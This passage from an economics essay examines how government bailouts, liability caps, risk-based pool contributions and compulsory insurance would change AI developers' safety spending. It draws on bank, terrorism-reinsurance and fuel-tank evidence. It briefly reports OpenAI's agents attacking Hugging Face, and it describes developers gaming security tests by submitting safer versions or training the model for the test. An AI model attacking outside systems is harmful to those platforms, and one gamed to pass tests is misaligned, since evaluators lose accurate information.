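People use the word "bailout" for policies with very different effects on safety. The government might pay victims what a bankrupt firm can't, protect the firm's owners and lenders from losses, or pass a law that limits how much the firm owes. The table compares these policies for a single firm that has $4 billion and causes a $10 billion accident.

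| Government policy | Owners lose | θ | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $4 billion | 0.4 | $69 million | 1.25% | $4 billion |
| Pays victims the rest | $4 billion | 0.4 | $69 million | 1.25% | $10 billion |
| Repays lenders who provided $1 billion of the firm's money | $3 billion | 0.3 | $55 million | 1.67% | $4 billion |
| Spares the owners half the time | $2 billion on average | 0.2 | $35 million | 2.5% | $4 billion or more |
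| Caps damages at $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.2 | $35 million | 2.5% | $2 billion |

If the government compensates the victims, the effect is like that of an exhaustion threshold, except that taxpayers pay instead of the other members. The firm's own incentive stays the same, but its business customers become less watchful.

A rescue that spares the owners does more damage. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government will pay in the firm's place, they expect to lose only $2 billion, and the firm halves its safety spending. If they think the chance is 75% or more, the firm spends nothing on safety. A rescue also saves the firm's future profits. In the earlier example with $8 billion of future profits at stake, a 50% chance of rescue would cut safety spending from $124 million to $90 million.

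Protecting lenders can, less obviously, also weaken the owners' incentive to invest in safety. Suppose lenders provided $1 billion of the firm's $4 billion and would lose it all after an accident. If they can see how safe the firm is, they charge a risky firm more interest, so the owners take the whole $4 billion loss into account. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to charge more for the risk, so the owners consider only their own $3 billion.

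A legal cap on liability works like a guaranteed rescue, except that the victims bear the losses above the cap. The cap weakens rich firms' safety incentives most. A firm that could pay the full $10 billion would cut its safety spending from $115 million to $35 million under the $2 billion cap.

Congress has sometimes combined limits on liability with public compensation. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute gives the example of vaccines in a RedState opinion article. After lawsuits threatened the vaccine supply, Congress moved many injury claims into a federal compensation programme and gave manufacturers considerable protection. But regulators also examine a vaccine's trials and must grant a licence before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States has no comparable licence for frontier AI models, so limiting liability would remove more of the pressure on developers to be careful.

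In a pool, hopes of a rescue also weaken peer monitoring. If the peers in the five-member example expect the government to pay their part of the loss half the time, each expects to save about $5.6 million a year, instead of $11.25 million, when one member raises its safety spending to the benchmark. That is less than the $8 million cost of an inspection, so it is no longer worthwhile for any peer to pay for one alone. Together the peers expect to save $22.5 million, which covers the $16 million that the member needs as compensation but leaves only $6.5 million for inspection. If they think the chance of a rescue is above about two thirds, their combined savings won't cover even the compensation.

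### Why rescue is likelier when many firms fail together

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that the government would probably prevent it. The government may also rescue small firms if enough of them fail at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows how this happens among banks. When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, and the regulator has no need to rescue anyone. When many fail, there aren't enough healthy buyers, so the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them.

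Banks can foresee this, so each has a reason to take the same risks as its rivals. If its investments go badly, theirs will too, and the government will probably help. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this problem affects small banks more, while the too-big-to-fail problem mainly affects large ones. A small bank that fails alone can expect little help, so it gains more from taking the same risks as other banks.

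The regulator faces a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which its best policy changes once a crisis arrives. Beforehand, it wants banks to believe that it will let them fail, but during the crisis, letting them fail may do more damage than rescuing them.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion for help that the government can't target precisely, such as a cut in interest rates. The government offers this help only when many banks are in trouble. The more banks rely on short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans, the likelier the help becomes, which makes the same risk safer and more attractive for other banks. This effect is called collective moral hazard. A bank that stays careful while the others take the risk gives up profits and gains little from the rescue.

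Some evidence suggests that governments behave as these models predict. *Too many to fail* (Wenkemann, 2018) cites a study by Brown and Dinc of bank failures in major emerging markets during the 1990s. The study found that governments were less likely to close or take over a bank when other banks were also weak.

It's harder to show that banks choose similar risks in order to be rescued. Before 2007, the German bank IKB and several Landesbanken (state-backed regional banks) used off-balance-sheet companies to invest in American mortgage securities. Wenkemann presents this as a possible example of herding. The banks may have expected the government to rescue them if they failed together, but they could also have copied one another because the investments looked profitable.

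### Shared models and suppliers in AI

An AI company could face the same temptation. Suppose a member with $4 billion has a 1.25% yearly chance of an accident, whether it builds on its own base model or the one the other four members use. If it fails alone with its own model, it expects the government to spare its owners one time in ten. A flaw in the shared model would bring down all five members together, and it then expects a rescue eight times in ten. Its owners' expected loss is $45 million a year with the separate model and $10 million with the shared one. The member would therefore pay up to $35 million a year to be exposed to the same flaw as its rivals.

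Part of this argument fits AI well. If one developer failed alone, its rivals could hire its researchers, buy its models and take over its customers. But if a flaw in a shared base model or a failure at a common cloud supplier disabled several developers, fewer firms could step in. Hospitals and banks that relied on the failed systems might lose service at the same time, which would increase the pressure on the government to act.

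The companies' financial ties could spread a failure even if their models had nothing in common. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, an opinion article by Horowitz, cites the International Monetary Fund on 14 disclosed AI deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. In many such deals, companies invest in their own customers, which then borrow to buy computing capacity. Horowitz also reports that NVIDIA has guaranteed as much as $118 billion of other parties' obligations. An accident that bankrupted one large customer could therefore hurt its suppliers and their lenders too.

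However, AI firms have ordinary reasons to share suppliers. Few companies make advanced chips, and a start-up can save years of work by building on an existing model. Common suppliers are therefore not evidence that firms are trying to make a rescue more likely. If firms share a model to save money, few would switch even if the government convinced them it would never rescue anyone. The government would also face the same pressure to help after a shared failure, whatever the firms had intended.

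### German savings banks after the end of state guarantees

The German state guaranteed the country's savings banks until a legal challenge in 2001, and the change offers a rare chance to see what happens when firms lose a government guarantee. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) compared these banks before and after they lost the guarantees with German banks that had never had them.

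In theory, a guarantee could make a bank more or less careful. As a VoxEU column on the study explains, creditors who expect a bailout have less reason to monitor a bank or demand higher interest when it takes risks. But a guarantee also lets the bank borrow cheaply, which makes it more valuable and gives its owners more to lose.

The data, from the German Savings Banks Association, covered 1996 to 2006 and matched the banks with their borrowers. After the guarantees ended, savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. In a 2012 version of the paper, Gropp and colleagues found that the average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.7%. A higher Z-score means that a company is less likely to go bankrupt. The average loan shrank by 17.5%.

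The 2010 version, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, reports that interest rates for the remaining borrowers rose by 0.46 percentage points. The savings banks also moved away from types of debt whose cost depends on the bank's risk. Banks that had never had the guarantee showed none of these changes. In his summary in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Houben (2014) writes that risk-taking at the two kinds of bank converged.

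The comparison makes it unlikely that a general change in the German economy caused the results, but something else that affected only savings banks in those years could explain part of them. The savings banks also kept their associations' insurance funds, so the study measures the effect of losing only one layer of protection. A bank that refuses risky borrowers is not necessarily making better decisions, since some of those loans may have been worthwhile.

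The Landesbanken lost the same guarantees, but their owners' incentives may have changed in more than one way. According to Hainz, an economist at the ifo Institute, the banks' credit ratings and value fell and their borrowing became more expensive. The government announced in July 2001 that the guarantees would end in 2005, and the banks could issue guaranteed bonds in the meantime. For those four years, a bank could borrow cheaply while its expected profits were already shrinking, which could encourage its owners to gamble. Anyone ending a guarantee for AI firms would have to consider the transition as well as the final rule.

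The study is good evidence that guarantees for a firm's creditors can increase risk. It does not show how much an AI developer would reduce safety work if it hoped for government help, because the savings banks had a legal guarantee, while AI firms would be guessing what a future government would decide.

### Federal reinsurance for terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer this cover and promised that the government would share very large losses. Under the terms that applied from 2020, an insurer first paid a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance. It then paid 20% of any further loss, and the government paid 80%, up to an overall limit of $100 billion. The government charged nothing in advance but could recover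 money later through surcharges on policyholders.

The insurer's 20% share is useful because it keeps some of the insurer's money at stake above the deductible. Suppose an AI developer that could pay for a $10 billion accident had a $4 billion deductible and then paid 20% of the remaining $6 billion. It would lose $5.2 billion, so its θ would be 0.52, and it would spend $82 million on safety. Without the 20% share, it would spend $69 million. Both figures are below the $115 million it would spend with no federal help.

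*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) examines how share prices responded to 13 events leading up to the Act. Share prices mostly fell in the industries the Act was most likely to affect, including banking, construction and transport, although federal support might be expected to raise the value of companies exposed to terrorism. One possible explanation given in the study is that the Act lowered investors' expectations of other federal help after an attack. If so, investors had already expected a rescue on better terms than those in the Act.

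This suggests that a formal backstop need not increase moral hazard if it replaces hopes of something more generous. But the share price movements could have other explanations. For example, the Act may have discouraged better private insurance. The study also didn't measure precautions, so it doesn't show whether property owners became less careful. Terrorism is an imperfect comparison because a building owner can improve security but does not decide whether someone attacks. An AI developer has much more control over the accidents its systems cause.

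### Requests for an AI backstop and the government's replies

The best-known request for an AI backstop concerned financing, not accidents. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that governments might help finance the company's computing infrastructure. Asked for details, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) explains that she meant loan guarantees, which would let OpenAI borrow more at lower interest rates.

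Friar retracted the suggestion that night. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman added the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had just ruled out any federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials confirmed the idea was not being considered.

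A loan guarantee could still affect safety, because the lenders would get their money back even if an accident bankrupted OpenAI. Senator Warren's office (2026) listed several earlier requests from OpenAI, including one to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. Unlike a guarantee, this credit would help a company whether or not it had an accident, so it wouldn't reduce θ. It may make the company more careful by giving it more to lose.

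In October 2026, Hindustan Times reported that some unnamed industry officials wanted a government backstop for accident liability. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes federal insurance like the scheme for nuclear plants, with a pricing model and public oversight. Stetler also proposes a federal tier for extreme losses.

The administration has publicly rejected liability protection for AI developers. At a House hearing on 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the laboratories were asking for a liability exemption and Congress shouldn't give them one (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Six days later he told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents'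 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

It's less clear that the laboratories had asked for what Bessent refused. The waiver Amodei wanted for safety discussions covered antitrust claims, not claims by accident victims. OpenAI had gone further by supporting an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, as FedScoop notes. Kendal suspects the companies want government protection in return for accepting regulation, but concedes there is "scant evidence" of such an arrangement.

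#### The November recommendation on cyberattacks

On 12 November 2026, the president's AI task force recommended temporary legal relief. It urged regulators to show at least 12 months of flexibility towards companies that voluntarily report security incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The task force particularly wanted operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

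Accounts differ on whether the relief also helps AI developers. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes it as an incentive for AI companies and a shift away from threatening them with punishment. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer go further in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, arguing that the relief protects developers from damages after incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

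The other reports don't support that conclusion. They describe leniency from regulators, mostly towards the companies under attack, rather than a limit on what victims can recover from a developer. However, a bank that expects no penalty may spend less on its own defences, although it may also report an attack sooner and help others avoid one.

### Are the refusals credible?

When officials say they won't rescue companies, safety spending increases only if the companies believe them. In the single-firm example, owners who see even a 25% chance of being spared cut safety spending from $69 million to $55 million.

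There are some reasons to believe the refusals. The administration took much the same position in November 2025 and September 2026, and leading Democrats have also opposed bailouts. In October, they drafted a House resolution against new funds or exceptional regulatory support for companies facing insolvency because of trouble in the AI market. It would direct support to harmed Americans instead, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. This matches the distinction between paying victims and protecting owners from losses. Maxine Waters, one of the sponsors, is the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, and her party won both houses in November. But the resolution had not been introduced when the article appeared, and it could not stop a later Congress from approving a bailout.

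Lenders also don't seem to count on a rescue. CoreWeave, a cloud provider with about $50 billion in debt, had bonds yielding almost 18% in November 2026, according to Horowitz. Insurance against its default cost about 13% of the insured debt a year. Lenders who were sure of a government rescue would have accepted much lower rates. But CoreWeave is an infrastructure company in financial trouble, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to a leading developer after an accident.

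Voters may also accept a rescue more readily for a company hurt by a general market panic than for one whose model has shut down hospitals. After such an accident, the government could compensate the victims generously and still let the shareholders lose everything.

One reason to doubt the refusals is that they are easy to make but could be very damaging to keep. A letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee warned in November 2025 that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy to leave officials no choice but to help. According to Pringle, Trump has declared that whoever wins in AI wins outright. An administration that thinks this way may find it hard to let a leading American developer collapse while Chinese rivals continue.

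The administration has already intervened at one AI company. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. The intervention involved no payment, so it doesn't prove that the government would cover the cost of an accident, but it does show that officials may step in when a company they consider important is in trouble.

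A government can also rescue a developer without calling it a bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition. An official could refuse a failing developer money but later rescue it with a large contract. If the owners expect this, they have less to fear from an accident.

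On balance, a government's promise not to rescue developers is most believable when a small developer fails alone and least believable when several large ones fail together, because that is when keeping the promise would do the most damage. A written policy stating whom the government would help, and on what terms, would probably be more convincing than a promise never to help anyone.

### Terms that limit the harm

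A government could charge companies for the protection in advance. In the single-firm example, a 50% chance of rescue is worth about $50 million a year to the owners once the firm has cut its safety spending to $35 million. A fee of that size would cover the average cost to taxpayers, but if the fee didn't depend on how safe the firm was, the firm would still spend only $35 million on safety.

Making the owners bear losses first does more for prevention. If the government spent nothing until the firm's whole $4 billion was used up, safety spending would return to $69 million. In *Too Many to Fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2004) suggest partially nationalising rescued banks. If the government took three quarters of the firm's shares whenever it stepped in, the owners would lose $3 billion with a rescue and $4 billion without one. With an even chance of each, θ would be 0.35 and the firm would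 spend $63 million on safety, close to what it would spend with no chance of rescue.

They also suggest letting healthy banks buy failed ones at a discount. A bank then has a reason to avoid its rivals' risks, because it can profit if they fail and it survives. The same rule might encourage an AI developer to use a different base model or cloud supplier from its rivals. But the survivor could then control much of the industry, which would make its own failure even harder for the government to accept.

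Managers make the safety decisions and may own few shares, so a rescue should also put their jobs at risk. The German evidence on regulators who acted against bank managers partly supports this. But the threat would have to be believable, and the government's efforts to restore NVIDIA's chief executive make it less so. Automatic dismissal could also do harm during an emergency if only the existing engineers and managers knew how to contain the model. The government could keep them for a limited time but remove their authority over new releases.

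Repayment by the industry can restore the incentive to monitor. If the four peers in the example had to repay everything the government spent on their behalf, each would again get the full saving from one member's improvement. Terrorism insurance uses surcharges in a similar way, and nuclear operators took on a similar burden when their retrospective premiums replaced federal indemnity. Repayment works poorly after a shared failure, when the surviving companies may have little money left.

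The government can also make its refusal more believable by reducing the damage a failure would do. Large banks must prepare plans for their own orderly failure, and AI developers could do the same. A plan might set aside enough money to run essential services for several months, name another operator that could take them over, and give that operator access to the necessary models and software. Officials could then let the shareholders lose their money without interrupting services that a hospital relies on.

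Keeping an AI service running after an accident is harder than keeping a bank open, because the model that caused the accident may be too dangerous to use. Customers such as hospitals and power companies would need a tested substitute, not just a new owner for the old system. The substitute should use a different base model and cloud supplier, because the same fault could otherwise disable both services.

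## Risk-based contributions, minimum safety spending and compulsory membership

A flat fee can cover the average cost of a government rescue without making any firm more careful, and contributions to a pool can have the same weakness. For instance, the US fund for oil spill damage gets most of its money from a per-barrel tax that is the same however well an oil company maintains its ships. Trout expects national funds like this to create more moral hazard than any other form of insurance, and finds them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A pool can avoid this problem by charging a member less when it becomes safer.

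### How a contribution restores the incentive

Suppose a member retains the share r of a loss and passes the rest, 1 − r, to the pool. Its yearly contribution has a fixed part and a part that depends on how risky it is. The fraction a measures how much of any change in the expected loss passed to the pool shows up in the contribution. Leaving out the fixed part, which the member can't change, it chooses its safety spending x to minimise

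x + r · p(x) · L + a(1 − r) · p(x) · L

The last two terms add up to θ · p(x) · L, where

θ = r + a(1 − r)

θ now includes both what the member pays through its contribution and what it pays after an accident. In the five-member example, a member with $4 billion and an exhaustion threshold has r = 0.4. If a = 0.5, then θ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

| a | θ | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability |
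|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat contribution) | 0.4 | $69 million | 1.25% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | $85 million | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | $97 million | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | $107 million | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1 | $115 million | 0.5% |

The pricing doesn't have to be perfect. A contribution that reflects only half of the expected loss achieves about 70% of the possible reduction in accident probability, because the first money spent on safety reduces the risk most. Contributions can also influence a judgment-proof member in a way that damages can't, because the member pays them every year before any accident.

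The contributions have to be large, however. With a = 1, the member would pay $75 million a year at its old level of safety and $30 million at the benchmark. The catastrophe bond coupons of about $10 million were too small to make this much difference. Contributions also have to change with the risk, since a fixed charge of $75 million would leave safety spending at $69 million.

Friedman's plan would charge firms only after a rival's accident, but it could work similarly. He compares it to the FDIC's formulas, which use several financial and risk measures to set what each bank pays. Suppose each firm's share of a rival's bill were proportional to its own accident probability. With five equal firms, one that cut its probability by 1% would cut its share of each bill by about 0.75%. This is equivalent to a = 0.75 and would raise safety spending to $107 million. If the shares depended only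 on size, a would be 0.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Some of the best evidence that risk-based pricing prevents accidents comes from American petrol stations. Federal rules from 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks, through either private insurance or a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners in such schemes typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and petrol taxes covered most of the cost.

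By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One insurer's rates for 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those rates, the owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them immediately instead of a year later. An earlier leak added 10% to 20% to the premium.

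The study used records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. The table shows the average number of leaks a year per 100 sites.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 4.0 |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.4 |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.8 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But the drop was larger in Michigan than in Illinois by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

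About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. These sites cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar sites in the other two states kept about the same number. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan didn't close a larger share of its sites than Illinois, but the ones it closed had leaked more.

The effect may be smaller than 23%. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 instead of 2.56, so the extra improvement was about 15% of the starting rate. Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, although they risked a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors tested the ground whenever a tank closed.

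Private insurers could also turn customers away, and one declined to cover a typical system from 1975 with unprotected steel tanks. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole switch from a lenient public fund to commercial insurance, not just the change in prices. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis there.

### What an AI pool could measure

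A tank's age and material are easy to check, hard to fake and good predictors of leaks. AI has no obvious equivalent. The inputs Friedman proposes, such as computing power and revenue, are fairly easy to verify, but they mostly reflect a firm's size. Friedman also warns that a law based on a fixed parameter count could soon miss dangerous models, because newer designs may achieve the same capabilities with fewer parameters. A contribution based on parameter count would have the same flaw.

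| Measure | What it can show | How a member could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, parameters, revenue | How much the firm does | Move work to an affiliate, or build a smaller model that is just as dangerous |
| Audits | Whether staff follow the firm's procedures | Choose a lenient auditor, or behave well only during the visit |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong so far | Stop looking for incidents, or classify serious ones as minor |
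| Security tests | How a system responds to attack | Train the model for the test, or submit a safer version than the one in use |

Incident records are the closest match to an insurer's usual data, but charging members for the incidents they report would penalize honest reporting. A developer that reports 20 near misses may be safer than one that reports none. The pool could instead charge members for incidents they concealed and for known problems they failed to fix.

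Security tests depend less on a member's honesty than its own reports do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use test scores in their pricing, as a partial substitute for past claims. It also calls for a standard rating schedule for AI agents, like the one insurers have for fire protection. But members may improve their scores without improving their systems. Suppose a better score lowers a contribution by $20 million, and a member can get it with either $15 million of real safety work or $3 million of practice on the test. The member will choose the practice. Unannounced tests on the versions a developer actually uses would make this harder. Even without such practice, scores are useful for pricing only if systems with better scores cause fewer accidents, which is very hard to establish for rare catastrophes.

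Audits can cover internal practices that tests miss, but their value depends heavily on who hires the auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans under which developers would choose and pay private organisations to certify them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers of this kind, and Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that judges a developer too leniently stands to lose its own money.

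### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers had money at stake but were still not good judges of their customers' security. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, in the hope that insurers would learn which safeguards worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. The market did expand, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds that most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. Insurers' questionnaires asked whether a company used encryption, for example, and a company could truthfully say yes even if its encryption was badly set up. Better security rarely led to a lower premium, so a was close to 0.

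*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that brokers and clients pressed cyber insurers for light assessments, and insurers feared losing business if they insisted on more. Insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept findings out of the record so that plaintiffs couldn't use them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to also demand symbolic safeguards that help in court but prevent few accidents. They are more hopeful about insurance for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

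Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring some basic controls, such as multi-factor authentication. He also thinks AI is easier to assess than nuclear power was at first, since an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to see how it responds. He argues that even crude prices help, because a developer that deploys its models more widely will pay more. That might slow a race to release new products, but it would not give a developer a reason to make each product safer.

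Trout's nuclear example raises a similar issue. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right despite having little data. But a pool needs to know which of its members are riskier than the others, and it can estimate the average correctly without knowing that. Trout accepts this point about cyber insurance, where claims in 2017 came to only about a third of premiums despite two major attacks. He notes that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers price individual customers accurately.

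The fuel-tank study is better evidence for pricing an AI system's routine failures than for pricing a disaster that has never happened. Trout cites it as evidence that insurance can reduce catastrophic pollution, but more than 6 in every 100 Michigan sites leaked each year in the early 1990s, and an average cleanup cost $125,000. Insurers could learn from thousands of claims.

### Minimum standards and spending floors

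A pool can require certain precautions even if it can't tell how likely each member is to cause a catastrophe. It might refuse to cover a developer that doesn't restrict access to its model weights. The pool then has to check only whether the restriction is in place, not how much it lowers the risk. Standards also help with members that are short of cash and would rather pay a higher contribution next year than spend money on safety now. But they give members no reason to do more than the minimum. Friedman suggests that mutuals could offer basic cover to firms that meet minimum standards and further cover to those that adopt additional safety practices.

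A standard works only if someone enforces it. The state fuel-tank funds officially required owners to meet federal technical standards, but administrators often paid the claims of owners who had not met them. William Foskett of the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that refusing to pay would delay the cleanup, which was the main purpose of the money. An AI pool would face the same dilemma, since refusing to pay after a catastrophe would mostly hurt the victims. The pool would do better to inspect members beforehand and charge more to any that fall short.

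Regulators can impose standards without a pool, but they have trouble enforcing them. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that firms ignore orders to manage their risks and that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt. It concludes that insurance can produce the right level of care even where orders and fines both fail.

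A spending floor looks like the simplest standard, but a member could meet it on paper without becoming safer. In the five-member example, the pool could require every member to spend $115 million a year on safety. As before, complying would leave a member that now spends $69 million worse off by $16 million a year. If it could relabel $46 million of ordinary engineering as safety work for less than $16 million in accounting and legal fees, it would do that instead, and its yearly accident probability would stay at 1.25%.

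A spending floor could also discourage useful changes. A developer that found a way to run the same tests at half the cost would have to spend the savings on something else that counted as safety. One that delayed a dangerous release might get no credit, because lost revenue doesn't appear in a safety budget. The pool should base its requirements on what members do and how their systems perform, but it could still collect spending figures as a warning sign. If a member cut its testing staff just before a major launch, inspectors would know to check its testing.

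### A levy for shared research

Neither standards nor accurate prices would lead members to fund enough common research, because each would still ignore the benefit to its rivals. An article from the Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about liability.

A compulsory levy can fix this. In the earlier example of a $10 million project that no developer would pay for alone, a levy of $2 million on each of the five would leave each of them $2 million better off. Insurers have paid for this kind of work before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers set up a research body for AI agents, like the one they support for highway safety.

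The levy should be in cash. If members could contribute staff time and value it themselves, they would be tempted to relabel product development as joint research. Members might also favour projects that make products more reliable for customers over those that protect outsiders, so independent researchers should help choose what to fund. The levy doesn't change θ, because a member owes it however safe the member is, so the pool would still need standards or risk-based contributions.

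### Who joins a voluntary pool and who leaves

Flat contributions can drive away the safest members. Suppose five firms can each afford a $10 billion accident and form a pool to cover losses above $4 billion. Four have a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident, and the fifth has a 2.5% chance. On average, the pool will pay $30 million a year for each careful firm and $150 million for the careless one. If they all contribute equally, each pays $54 million a year.

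A careful firm then pays $24 million a year more than its cover is worth on average, so it will leave unless it is very keen to avoid a sudden loss. The careless firm pays $96 million less than its cover is worth and wants to stay. Economists call this adverse selection. Accurate pricing would solve the problem here by charging each careful firm $30 million and the careless one $150 million.

Pricing alone won't attract a judgment-proof firm, which has little reason to buy cover that mainly protects its victims. A voluntary pool could therefore miss the firms that most need supervision, unless customers or the law required cover.

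Selection also makes pools harder to study. Yin and colleagues cite research by Wheelock and Wilson on the deposit insurance system that Kansas once ran, in which insured banks were more likely to fail than uninsured ones. As with other state schemes, however, reckless banks may have chosen to be insured. The fuel-tank study mostly avoids this problem because every owner needed cover, and state funds were so cheap that owners bought private insurance only where no fund was available.

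Members may also time their exit to their advantage. If a pool collects contributions after an accident, it should bill every firm that belonged on the day of the accident, including any that have since resigned. A long notice period would stop a developer from leaving just before it released a risky model. The pool has limited freedom to choose its members. Federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company, as Trout notes.

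### Compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks

Trout proposes making insurance compulsory for a few frontier developers. It would cover only named catastrophic risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. Trout would not accept a pure captive, an insurer owned by the only company it insures, because the developer would in effect be insuring itself and nobody independent would check its work.

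He expects much less from a broad requirement for many AI firms to insure against everyday harms, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers could then exclude catastrophes, sell small policies and adjust their prices as claims came in. An insurer that might lose $2 billion in one accident can't wait for claims to set its prices, so it would have a strong reason to study the risk and inspect the developer beforehand.

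Nobody currently sells this cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but would probably not go far beyond $500 million. Many insurers are instead trying to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. Trout proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual and threatening to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they don't.

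The effect on safety would depend on how rich the developer is. In a $10 billion accident, a developer with $4 billion would still lose everything, and its insurer would pay the victims another $2 billion. If the premium reflected half of the insurer's expected loss, θ would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and safety spending from $69 million to $80 million. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would lose only $8 billion with the policy, and if the premium were flat, its safety spending would fall from $115 million to $104 million. Some of the largest developers may already be able to pay that much. The insurance would make such a developer safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweighed the moral hazard.

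#### Entry barriers, capture and displaced regulation

A compulsory policy could keep new companies out. At premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less. He also argues that banning captive insurers protects smaller developers, because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and leave their rivals to find cover on their own. But the established developers would own the mutual, and they could still write standards to suit their own methods. New companies would need a way to appeal to an outside regulator.

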